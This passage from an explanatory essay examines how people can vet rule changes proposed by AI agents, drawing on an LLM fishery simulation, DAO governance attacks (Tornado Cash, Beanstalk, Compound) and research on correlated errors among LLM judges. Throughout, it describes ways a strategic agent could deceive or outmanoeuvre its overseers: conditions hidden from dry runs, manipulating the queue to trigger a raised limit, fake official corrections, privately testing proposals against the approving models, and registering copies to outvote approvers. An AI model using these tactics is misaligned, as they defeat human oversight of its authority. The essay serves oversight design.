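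Rehm also let one agent enact laws alone. Every removal proposal on the fatal lake then became law, but only 15.0% of groups succeeded, which is not significantly better than 2.5%. The lone rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the vote. Success rose to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs, when agents reasoned at length before acting, and to the same rate when groups instead started with a shared reserve of 100 units. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed members, but ten of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members. The voters' reluctance to remove anyone was therefore only part of the problem.

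### What the ballot showed

Each ballot gave a law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a list of "Effects if enacted" taken from the dry run. The dry run tested only the current state of the lake, so the list included any agent the law would remove immediately but left out removals that would happen only when fish ran short. One law passed 5–0 with a preview that showed all five agents staying active, but two rounds later it removed four of them.

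The previews informed authors as well as voters. About 98% of removal laws selected members by a formula, so an author might not know who its law would remove until the dry run. On the fatal lake, authors without extended reasoning voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only other members, and 19% of the time when it listed the author.

### One law, shown in different ways

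The laws in these runs differed in many respects, so Rehm also ran a controlled replay using a single law that one group had passed. When the fish stock falls to a threshold, this law cuts catches to the minimum and removes any agent too poor to survive. Rehm set the threshold either above the current stock, so that the removal happened immediately and the preview named the victim, or at 10 fish, so that the removal was deferred. Control versions helped the poorest agent instead of removing it. A final version deferred the removal but added a truthful warning that named the agent that would be removed.

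| Version of the law | Approval |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal, victim named | 8.3% |
| Immediate help | 60.1% |
| Deferred removal | 54.7% |
| Deferred help | 63.0% |
| Deferred removal with a warning | 32.6% |

When the effect was immediate, approval was 52 percentage points lower for a law that removed a member than for one that helped a member, but the gap was only 8 points when the effect was deferred. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the smaller gap. Half the ballots carried a summary that mentioned the removal, and the other half carried the full source code instead. Among voters who were shown the code for the deferred removal, 80% mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

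Showing voters the code cut approval of the deferred removal from 74.3% to 35.4%. But it also cut approval of the immediate removal from 12.3% to 4.2%, and of the harmless deferred help from 80.8% to 45.2%. Voters who saw the code were more cautious about all three proposals, and seeing it did little to help them distinguish deferred removal from deferred help.

The jump from 8.3% to 54.7% overstates the effect of presentation, because deferring a removal changes what the law does as well as how it appears on the ballot. A removal that happens only if fish run short may never happen, so a sensible voter could object to it less. In the live runs, groups enacted 66 removal laws whose previews named no victim, and the group later removed someone in only 24 of these cases.

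The warning gives a cleaner test because it left the law unchanged. It lowered approval by 22 points, slightly less than half of the 46-point gap. Nearly all of that drop came from voters who learned that they would go, whose approval fell from 55.0% to 13.9%. Among voters warned about a colleague, approval fell only from 54.4% to 51.3%. This is discouraging for institutions like the purchasing company, whose approvers would mostly read about risks to other people.

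In a follow-up experiment, the preview of an immediate removal left out the victim's name and read "1 agent: REMOVED from the game". Approval was 15.0%, compared with 9.3% when the preview gave the name and 55.0% for the deferred removal. Delaying the removal therefore raised approval much more than hiding the name did.

All the voters were language models, and the replay used one law about one kind of harm. People might react differently, especially to a mundane rule such as a spending limit. Seven of the eight models approved the deferred removal more often than the immediate one, but eight is a small sample. When Rehm counted each model once in the follow-up, none of the differences stayed significant after correction. Longer reasoning did not remove the gap in the live runs on the fatal lake, where 12.9% of removal laws with a named victim passed, compared with 55.6% of deferred ones.

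Short notes placed before the ballot also had large effects. Rehm tested them separately with another removal law, keeping the ballots otherwise identical. With no note, 34% of voters on the fatal lake accepted their own removal. That rose to 91% after a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% after one telling voters to put their own survival first. The note praising sacrifice also promised that it would be rewarded, so it changed more than the tone.

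A proposer doesn't normally write the voters' instructions, but it may be able to imitate them. In an exploratory test on one model, a fake official correction raised approval of a removal from 7.5% to 92.5%. The correction falsely stated that the lake was failing, that the victim had consented and that support was guaranteed afterwards. This is another reason to give approvers, human or AI, evidence that the proposer doesn't control.

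### Previewing conditions that have not happened

A strategic proposer can easily hide a change from a dry run that shows only immediate effects. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes raising its limit from $2,000 to $8,000 whenever more than 50 orders are waiting. If 20 are waiting today, the dry run shows no change. The agent also handles the orders, so it may be able to let the queue grow past 50.

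The company could run the rule under several scenarios, such as a queue of 60 orders or the loss of a major supplier. If the rule is code, software can list the conditions in it and search for circumstances that would trigger each one. The approvers should choose the scenarios, because the agent could pick ones in which the rule does nothing. A rule written in ordinary sentences has no such list, so somebody other than the agent would have to work out the worst plausible case. Even a thorough dry run can't show how people will react to a rule, so the company would need a live trial to find that out.

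These previews would also catch honest mistakes. One law in the fishery was supposed to top up poor agents' savings, but it didn't take the money from the treasury, so the software would cancel every payment. The law passed its dry run because no agent was poor enough then to trigger a payment.

More disclosure doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the fatal lake case, voters who saw the victims' names rejected laws that might have kept the rest of the group alive. Where approvers have a personal stake, a preview could show how many people a change would affect and how much, but not their names. Hiding names can also hide favouritism, so someone without a stake should still see them.

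### The Tornado Cash attack

The agents in the fishery got the law they had voted for, but in May 2023 the system at Tornado Cash ran a different program from the one its members had approved. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of a digital token vote on changes through its decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Each proposal points to a program at a blockchain address, and the system runs that program if the proposal passes.

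The attacker submitted a proposal that resembled one the members had already passed. According to OpenZeppelin (2023), a blockchain security company, the proposal's program contained an extra function that let it delete itself. After the members approved the proposal, the attacker deleted the program and put a new one at the same address, which was possible because Ethereum assigns addresses predictably. The new program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the organisation.

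Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker had sold about 470,000 of the organisation's tokens by 26 May. The attacker then unexpectedly proposed to give control back. That proposal passed the same day with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The other members were lucky, since the attacker had enough votes to defeat them.

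An accurate dry run before the vote would not have revealed the attack, because the program at the address was still harmless. The source code showed that the program could delete itself, but only a reader who knew why that was dangerous would have seen it as a clue. As Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* notes, the program that ran was not the one token holders had voted for.

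Approvers can close this gap by approving an exact text instead of a location. The system would store a digital fingerprint of the approved program and everything it depends on, and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. The same gap can exist without a blockchain. If the purchasing approvers let the agent buy from "suppliers on the approved list", and the agent can edit the list, they have approved any supplier it adds later.

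### Who should write the summary?

Most deceptive DAO proposals need no such trick, because few voters compare the description with the code. In *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) checked 25,051 proposals with automated tools and found that in about 90% the description and code were not consistent. Most of these proposals came from one platform, Aragon, but by the same figures about 80% of the others failed too. Many failures were omissions, such as a missing amount, and the tools made some errors. Even so, a dishonest description doesn't stand out when incomplete ones are normal.

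*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch between a proposal's description and its code was central to 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs, which cost about $201 million in total. In one, the attacker closely copied the description of an earlier, legitimate proposal by the Pepe Cash DAO. The attacker's description promised a transfer to the organisation's marketing wallet, but the code sent the tokens to an address the proposer controlled. The copied wording probably made the proposal look routine.

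Some voting sites show a preview of what a proposal will do, but the proposer may have supplied it. Cai and colleagues built a system that generates its own preview. It copies the state of the blockchain just after a proposal arrives, simulates a successful vote and runs the proposal's code. This worked for 89.3% of 10,190 past proposals. A language model then has to find a passage in the proposal's description that justifies each action. If the action moves money or control, the passage must give a specific address, amount or operation, so a vague phrase like "responsibilities may be adjusted" is not enough.

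The full system caught 98.3% of mismatches, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. Checking each action separately was important. In a smaller test, GPT-4o caught 83.0% of mismatches when it had to justify every action, compared with 46.6% when it gave one overall verdict on a proposal.

Attackers can still get through. When Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite malicious descriptions, about 20% of attempts succeeded if the attacker knew the general method, and about 30% if it knew the exact instructions. The attacker in these tests was no more capable than the checker, so a more capable one might succeed more often. The system also runs the code under present conditions, so it could miss an effect that appears later or a program that somebody replaces after the vote.

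A company can apply the same idea to rules written in ordinary language. Someone other than the proposer would write the summary from the rule itself, before reading the proposer's account of it. For each change, the summary would state who gains what power, under what conditions and up to what limit. Any difference between the summary and the proposer's description is a reason to examine the rule more closely.

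The model that summarises a proposal should also be different from the one that wrote it. In the fishery, a single model wrote the laws, summarised them and cast the votes. A comment in one of its laws described a "fair lottery" to decide who would go, but the code ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

Having human experts review every proposal would be safer still, but Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that such audits are slow and expensive. A company could run an automated comparison on every proposal and pay for an audit only when the rule would transfer money or control.

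### Two changes in one vote

Even a perfect summary doesn't help an approver who wants only half of a proposal. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes two changes, paying suppliers in advance and skipping competing quotes. The table shows what each change is worth to approvers A to E, with negative numbers for losses.

| Proposal | A and B, each | C and D, each | E | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in advance | +3 | −1 | −5 | Fails 2–3 |
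| Skip quotes | −1 | +3 | −5 | Fails 2–3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | −10 | Passes 4–1 |

Each change would fail by itself, but the package passes. Legislators call this logrolling. The package leaves the five approvers worse off by 2 in total. If E lost only 2 from each change instead of 5, the votes would be the same, but the package would leave the group better off by 4. So you can't tell from the result of the vote whether a bundle is good or bad for the group.

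A proposer can also attach an unpopular change to a popular one, which legislators call a rider. In the running example, the highest limit the agent could get was 8, because the approver whose ideal is 5 likes 8 just as much as the fallback of 2. Suppose the agent combines the limit with a fraud check that each approver values as much as moving the limit $2,000 closer to their ideal. The approver at 5 will then accept a limit of 10 to get the check, and so will the approvers at 6 and 7. The agent gets a limit $2,000 higher by adding the fraud check, which all five approvers would have passed on its own.

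### Do single-subject rules work?

The constitutions of 41 US states prohibit bundling more than one subject into a bill, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *One-Subject Rule*.

In *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, Marshfield (2026) traces single-subject rules through 63 debates at state constitutional conventions. In Pennsylvania, legislators from Philadelphia and Pittsburgh wanted a transport route between their cities but held only 19% of the seats. Rural districts demanded their own canals in return for support, and these took 55% of the project's spending. The rural canals were unprofitable and contributed to the state's default in 1842. Delegates who debated a single-subject rule in 1837 had this kind of bargain over local projects in mind.

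There is little evidence that single-subject rules work, and Marshfield knows of no robust quantitative study of their effect on legislatures. Laws granting favours to particular people or places became much rarer in Indiana after 1851, but the state had also restricted such laws directly, so the single-subject rule may have contributed little to the decline. Bills on general policy seem to have remained as wide-ranging as before.

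One difficulty is deciding what counts as a subject. *The Single-Subject Rule*, a law article, reports that neither courts nor commentators have found a clear and consistent definition. In 1837, a delegate in Pennsylvania pointed out that money for three separate bridges could count as one subject and still be a trade of votes. The purchasing agent could likewise put almost anything under "procurement efficiency".

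Enforcement also varies. A political scientist told CSG Midwest (2024) that Minnesota's rule had been "de facto dead" for a quarter of a century, but North Dakota's supreme court struck down a broad spending bill in 2023. Marshfield cites research on citizens' ballot initiatives which found that judges' policy preferences best predicted how strictly they applied the rule. A company that asks someone to enforce a rule against bundling may therefore be giving that person an extra veto.

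Marshfield would let most bundles go to the voters. A majority that passes a bundle presumably prefers it to the present law, and voters can usually judge this when rival groups campaign on each side. This argument is reasonable for a contested public vote but weaker for a small panel with a single proposer and no opposing campaign. Being better than the fallback is also a low standard, since a limit of 10 with a fraud check meets it just as well as a limit of 5 with one.

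### Voting item by item

Marshfield also suggests that courts could split a compound initiative into separate questions instead of striking it down. A company can adopt this more easily than a single-subject rule, because nobody has to define a subject. Any approver could ask for a separate vote on any part of a proposal. In the first example, both changes would then fail. In the second, the fraud check would pass unanimously and the agent could get no more than 8.

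Splitting a proposal can separate changes that belong together. Suppose most approvers would accept a limit of 6 only with monthly audits. In separate votes, the limit could pass while the audits fail, leaving a limit without audits, which few of them wanted. The approvers can avoid this by making the limit conditional on the audits passing.

If the agent controls the order of separate votes, it could also use the sequence to reach an outcome that no majority would choose directly. The approvers should set the order themselves or vote on all the items at once.

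An agent that expects its package to be split may leave out the fraud check, because including it no longer helps get the limit raised. The approvers can still adopt the check if they are allowed to propose it themselves.

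## How much protection does a supermajority add?

Even when the approvers vote on each part of a proposal separately, three of the five can pass any part over the objections of the other two. A supermajority threshold requires the agent to satisfy more of them. In the purchasing example, with the fallback at 2, the highest limits the five approvers will accept are still 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

| Votes needed | Decisive approver | Highest limit the agent can get |
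|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Ideal of 5 | 8 |
| 4 of 5 | Ideal of 4 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | Ideal of 3 | 4 |

A higher threshold makes a more reluctant approver's vote decisive. In this example, each extra vote required lowers the result by $2,000 because the approvers' ideals are $1,000 apart. If the ideals were 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, going from a simple majority to unanimity would lower the result only from 8 to 7.6. A higher threshold therefore adds little protection when the approvers have nearly the same ideals, as on a panel of five copies of one model.

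A bad fallback can cancel the benefit of a supermajority. If rejecting the proposal left the agents with no authority to buy anything, the proposing agent could get a limit of 8 under a four-fifths rule, the same limit it gets under a simple majority when the fallback is 2.

The agent also adapts its request to the threshold. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* points out that a voting rule affects which proposal people vote on as well as whether it passes. Earlier research on voters with different information took the proposal as given and concluded that unanimity was inferior to majority rule. In the purchasing case, a four-fifths rule would defeat a request for 8, but an agent that knows the rule will ask for 6.

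### Good changes that fail and bad rules that stay

Suppose the limit is already 4, and somebody proposes 5. The three approvers whose ideal limits are 5, 6 and 7 want the change, and the other two don't. The proposal passes under a simple majority but fails under a four-fifths rule, although 5 is the median approver's ideal.

The four-fifths requirement also protects rules that are too loose. If the limit is 6 and an approver proposes cutting it to 5, the approvers at 3, 4 and 5 vote yes and the other two vote no, so the cut fails by one vote. No proposal can change a limit anywhere from 4 to 6. Under unanimity that range widens to 3 to 7, while under a simple majority only a limit of 5 is safe from change.

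This weakens the case for a supermajority considerably. The four-fifths rule cuts the agent's first gain from 8 to 6, but then prevents the approvers from undoing that gain. With a simple majority and the right to make their own proposals, they could have lowered the limit to 5.

A company can avoid this by requiring four votes to raise the limit and three to lower it. The agent still gets no more than 6 at first, and the approvers can then cut the limit to 5, where it stays. Somebody has to decide which changes count as loosening a rule, which is easy for a single number but harder for a new exemption that comes with extra paperwork.

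The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed the choice of threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The best rule for that person has the lowest total of two costs. External costs come from decisions that others make against the person's interests, and they fall as the required share of votes rises, reaching zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required share.

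Suppose an approver expects external costs of 12 if a change needs three votes, 5 if it needs four and 0 if it needs all five, while the decision costs are 3, 6 and 20. The totals are 15, 11 and 20, so requiring four votes is best. Decision costs jump at unanimity because the group then needs every member's vote. With a lower threshold, it can turn to another member if one asks too much for a vote. Under unanimity, the approver at 3 can refuse every increase until the agent promises to handle that approver's orders first.

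Buchanan and Tullock conclude that people will want near-unanimous agreement on decisions that could seriously damage their existing rights, and will accept a lower threshold for routine matters. A company could likewise require three approvals to change the wording of an order form and four to raise a spending limit.

In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always choose unanimity if decision costs were negligible. AI approvers can vote in seconds, but faster voting doesn't remove all decision costs, which for Buchanan and Tullock include the value of agreements that the group never reaches. And unanimity reduces external costs to zero only if members recognise harmful proposals.

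### Why 64%?

When several issues are at stake, an agent can move the approvers from rule to rule by assembling a different majority for each step. A high enough threshold can sometimes prevent this. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the policy preferred by the mean voter, whose position is the average of all voters' positions.

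The simplest version of the result, from their *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), assumes that each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. If someone proposes an alternative to the mean voter's policy, the voters who prefer the alternative are those on its side of a line midway between the two policies. If the electorate is large and opinion has a single broad peak, with no separate camps, that side can contain at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63.2%.

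The result fails if voters form camps. If three equal camps sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the mean is at the centre. The midpoint of any side is closer to two of the corners than the centre is, so two camps, or 67% of the voters, will prefer it. Small panels can have the same problem. In the earlier example where the agent led three approvers from Z to W, two of the three (67%) supported each step, so a 64% rule would not have blocked any of the steps.

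Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the mean voter's policy is safe once it is in force, not that an agenda setter will propose it.

Higher thresholds also do little to slow an agent that redistributes benefits. By Ali and colleagues' bound, a proposer facing five voters needs at most three rounds when the threshold is three votes, and at most five when it is four. Two more rounds are a small obstacle to an AI agent, and the result holds at any threshold short of unanimity.

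### Rewarding the voters who say yes

An agenda setter can also get a large majority for a proposal that harms everyone who votes for it. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) gives an example with 100 legislators and one agenda setter, who makes a proposal in each of two periods. Each proposal would tax every legislator $10,000, raising $1 million. If it fails, nobody pays.

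In the second period the setter needs 51 votes. It offers 51 legislators $10,001 each, so that each gains a dollar after tax, and keeps the remaining $489,949. In the first period it proposes to keep the whole $1 million, and warns that it will leave anyone who votes no out of the group of 51 in the second period.

A legislator who expects the other 99 to vote yes knows that the first proposal will pass either way. Voting no means a certain loss of $10,000 in the second period, whereas voting yes gives a 51% chance of being among the winners and cuts the expected loss to about $4,900. So the legislator votes yes, and so does everyone else. The threat is credible because the setter loses nothing by leaving out one legislator instead of another.

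If the second vote needed 80 legislators instead of 51, the setter would have to pay 80 of them and would keep only $199,920 in that period. But it could still exclude 20, so its threat would still work and it would take the full $1 million in the first period. Dahm and Glazer therefore find that supermajorities "limit but do not eliminate" the setter's power. Requiring unanimity in the second period would remove this threat, because the setter would need every vote and could not exclude anyone.

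Rewards can also come from outside the vote. Dahm and Glazer's later version, *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (2015), notes that a busy agenda setter could get similar results by giving priority to its past supporters. The purchasing agent, for example, could process their orders first. Requiring unanimity would not prevent this. A secret ballot might not either, because the setter can threaten to favour newcomers over all existing members unless the vote is unanimous.

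The legislators' behaviour depends on what they expect from one another. In an extended model where another round may always follow, Dahm and Glazer show that legislators can tacitly agree to reject every exploitative proposal and to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. With three legislators and a punishment lasting one round, this works if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This is only one of several possible outcomes, and exploitation can also continue.

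There is no direct evidence that an AI agent has used this strategy. Still, a company can cheaply remove the means of using it by having ordinary software process orders in a fixed sequence. The model is also a reason not to treat a 5–0 vote as proof that a proposal is good for all five approvers.

### When approvers make mistakes

So far the approvers have known what they were voting on. Now suppose the agent proposes a harmful change, and each of the five approvers has a 20% chance of missing the harm and voting yes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least *k* of them miss it is

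Σ C(5, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(5−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 5.

The harmful change passes 5.8% of the time under a simple majority and 0.7% of the time when four of five votes are required, so requiring one more vote cuts its chance of passing by a factor of more than eight.

If all five always make the same mistakes, the change passes 20% of the time under every threshold, and four of the approvers add no protection. Real panels fall between this extreme and full independence. In a simple model, the approvers share a single judgement in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two approvers' errors.

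| Correlation between errors | 3 of 5 needed | 4 of 5 needed | 5 of 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, requiring four votes instead of three still helps, but the harmful change passes about ten times as often as it would if the errors were independent. Requiring unanimity instead of four votes adds almost no protection.

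### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different developers can share mistakes (see the earlier discussion of AI approvers), and several recent studies measure how much this weakens a panel.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

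Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

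*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

*k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. On 5.1% of the items, all nine models were wrong. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The exact figures may not carry over to rule changes, because these questions are partly matters of interpretation and some of the models are now old.

Pairing models from different families reduces the correlation but may not reduce joint mistakes by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

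*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two approvers each miss 20% of harmful changes, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. In their tests, however, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate reviewer may therefore be worth more than one from a different developer.

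No approval threshold can block a harmful change that every approver misses, and correlations between pairs of approvers can understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is imprecise because it rests on so few problems.

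People's errors seem to overlap less than language models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Replacing two of five AI approvers with attentive people could therefore improve the panel more than adding several more models.

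None of these studies used questions chosen to exploit the models' shared weaknesses, but a strategic agent could write proposals that do. If it has access to the models on the panel, it can privately test different versions of a proposal and submit only one that they all accept.

### Strict reviewers and rejected improvements

Other recent evidence is more favourable to AI reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models on code that describes computer hardware. Most of them rarely accepted faulty code. Only one module caused all 12 to fail, because its written specification did not match the reference answer. The models' more common mistake was rejecting correct code, which they did between 2% and 59% of the time.

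*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary programs. Six reviewers wrongly accepted about 1% of faulty programs and wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct ones. When prompted for more than a verdict, they wrongly rejected 16.0% of correct programs, but their rate of wrongful acceptances barely changed.

With reviewers like these, a high threshold blocks many good changes. Suppose each of five approvers independently rejects 10.6% of good changes. A simple majority would block 1% of good changes, a four-of-five rule 9% and unanimity 43%. If the approvers tend to reject the same good changes, unanimity blocks fewer of them, so correlation reduces this drawback of a high threshold as well as its benefit.

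Ullah and Serwadda (2026) observed this trade-off in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. They formed every possible jury of one to six models from a pool of six, and a jury accepted a database query only if all its members judged it correct. Some single models accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Juries with weaker models tended to do worse.

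A majority of models can also outvote one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A higher threshold would make it easier for a correct minority to block a bad change, but also for a mistaken minority to block a good one.

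Rule changes are harder to judge than code, so approvers will probably miss more than 1% of the harmful ones. The company can measure how often its approvers miss harmful changes and how often they reject good ones by planting proposals of both kinds. If they miss few harmful changes but reject many good ones, a simple majority may be the better rule.

### A supermajority of borrowed votes

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent cannot change who votes. When this assumption failed at Beanstalk, a blockchain organisation, in April 2022, about $182 million was lost.

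Beanstalk ran a digital currency on Ethereum and gave voting power to people who deposited assets with it. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect once it was a day old. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, waited a day and then took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans.

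A higher threshold would only have required a larger loan. If the existing members hold *V* votes and all oppose a proposal, an attacker who needs a share *q* of the total has to add *Vq*/(1 − *q*) votes, which is 2*V* for a two-thirds majority and 4*V* for four fifths. The protection has to come from excluding votes acquired after a set date.

A supermajority adds less protection when voters are easy to copy, as AI agents are. If every registered agent had a vote in the purchasing company, the proposing agent's allies could outvote five opponents under a four-fifths rule by registering 20 copies. The company should name the approvers before a proposal arrives and give one vote to each independent judge, so that copies of the same model share a vote. Models from different developers are harder to classify if they make mostly the same mistakes, and the company would have to measure how much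 their mistakes overlap.

### Turnout at Compound

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, guarded against last-minute borrowing by counting only the votes that people held before voting began. In July 2024 a group of large token holders proposed, in Proposal 289, putting 499,000 of the organisation's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group ran. The group's earlier proposals had not succeeded, but this one passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, and much of the support came from the group's own holdings.

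Holders voted only about 13% of Compound's 10 million tokens, and fewer than 7% were enough to pass the proposal. Opponents called it an attack on the organisation, and supporters called it a legitimate investment. Either way, one vote per token gave a few large holders far more influence than they would have had under a rule of one vote per independent judge.

Proposal 289 won 51.8% of the votes cast, so a 60% threshold would have defeated it. To reach two thirds against the same opposition, the group would have needed about 585,000 more votes. But a threshold based on votes cast protects much less when opponents stay away. With half as many votes against it, the proposal would have won 68%, enough to pass even a two-thirds threshold.

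Institutions use a quorum, a minimum level of participation, to deal with low turnout. Compound required at least 400,000 votes in favour, which the proposal easily exceeded. If a quorum counts everyone who takes part, opponents can sometimes defeat a proposal by staying away. Suppose the purchasing panel needs four members present and a simple majority of those voting. If three approvers support a change and two oppose it, the opponents can block it by both staying away.

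Requiring four yes votes from the five named approvers, whether or not all five are present, avoids both problems. A change can't pass because its opponents were travelling, and nobody gains by staying away. The rule needs precise wording, because "four fifths" could mean four fifths of the members or of the votes cast. The US Senate approved the Twelfth Amendment by 22 votes to 10 when it had 34 members. That was more than two thirds of those voting but less than two thirds of the whole Senate.

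Compound also had a two-day delay before a passed proposal took effect. During that time the two sides negotiated, and the group agreed to cancel Proposal 289 in return for work on a new product that would pay token holders. The delay prevented the transfer, but the group still gained something from winning the vote.

Beanstalk's waiting period came before the vote, when the attacker did not yet hold the votes and the danger was easy to miss. The proposal took effect as soon as it passed. A delay after the vote gives people time to notice an unexpected result, but someone must be watching and able to stop the change. The purchasing company could notify all five approvers of the result, wait three working days before raising a limit, and let any two of them send the change back for another vote.

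## What does a trial period reveal?

A trial period can show the purchasing approvers how staff, suppliers and fraudsters respond to the new limit, which a dry run cannot. A delay after the vote gives the approvers time to notice a surprising result, but it doesn't show them how the limit works. The company bears the effects of the rule, good or bad, throughout the trial.

### When is a trial worth running?

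Suppose the agent asks for a limit of $6,000. The approvers can reject it, adopt it for two years, or try it for three months and then decide. They think there is a 30% chance that the rule is bad. A good rule would save the company $4,000 a month, and a bad one would cost it $10,000 a month. The trial has an 80% chance of exposing a bad rule, and returning to the old limit would then cost another $10,000.

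Adopting the rule outright has an expected value of 24 × (0.7 × 4,000 − 0.3 × 10,000), or −$4,800, so without a trial the approvers should reject it. With a trial, a good rule still saves $96,000 over the two years. A bad one costs $40,000 if the approvers catch it and $240,000 if they don't. The expected value is

0.7 × 96,000 − 0.3 × (0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 240,000) = $43,200.

More generally, a trial is better than outright adoption by

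*pd*[(*H* − *T*)*h* − *c*].

Here *p* is the chance that the rule is bad, *d* the chance that the trial exposes it, *h* the harm per month, *T* the length of the trial, *H* the whole period and *c* the cost of reversal. In the example this comes to $48,000.

The formula overstates the value of a trial because it assumes that a good rule never looks bad by accident and that approvers who adopt a rule outright never reconsider it. It also leaves out harm that comes all at once. If a bad rule would cause an extra loss of $150,000 in its first week, the value of the trial falls from $43,200 to −$1,800, and the approvers should reject the proposal or try it with only a few agents.

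### Harms that come late or seldom

The chance of detection is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Suppose the higher limit lets through a $300,000 fraud once every three years on average. That costs about $8,300 a month, nearly as much as the bad rule in the example, but a three-month trial has only an 8% chance of including one. At that rate of detection, the trial in the example would be worth nothing. The company would need to run the trial for about nine years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fraud.

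A clean record can also look more reassuring than it is. If 1% of orders were fraudulent, the company would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no fraud in 300 orders.

Other harms are certain but slow to appear. A supplier that learns nobody checks orders below $6,000 may wait to raise its prices until its contract comes up for renewal, long after a three-month trial has ended.

The company can recover some of this missing evidence by applying the new limit to five years of its past orders and counting the frauds between $2,000 and $6,000 that people stopped by refusing to sign. This costs little and exposes nobody to harm, but it can't show new frauds that the higher limit would attract.

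### Why approvers may refuse even to try

Voters sometimes reject a change that would benefit most of them. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik attributed this to uncertainty about who would benefit.

Suppose a new purchasing rule would give three of the five approvers a gain of 3 each and the other two a loss of 2 each. A and B know they would gain. C, D and E know only that one of them would gain and two would lose, so each expects (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, and votes no. The rule fails by three votes to two, although the group would gain 5 in total.

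If the rule came into force anyway, the third winner would learn that they benefit and vote with A and B to keep it. The opposite mistake tends not to last, because a majority can repeal a rule that looked attractive but turned out to hurt them. Uncertainty therefore favours the existing rule.

A trial would show which of C, D and E gains, but they have the same reason to refuse the trial as to refuse the rule. They can work out that a majority will want to keep the rule afterwards, whichever of them turns out to be the winner, so voting for the trial is much the same as voting for the rule. To get past this refusal, the winners could promise to compensate the losers, or someone with higher authority could order the trial over the group's objections.

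### Stockholm's congestion charge

In Stockholm, politicians imposed a trial of congestion charges that most residents did not want. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid up to €6 a day to enter or leave the city centre from 3 January to 31 July 2006. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that the small Green party demanded the trial in return for supporting the national Social Democratic government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce charges.

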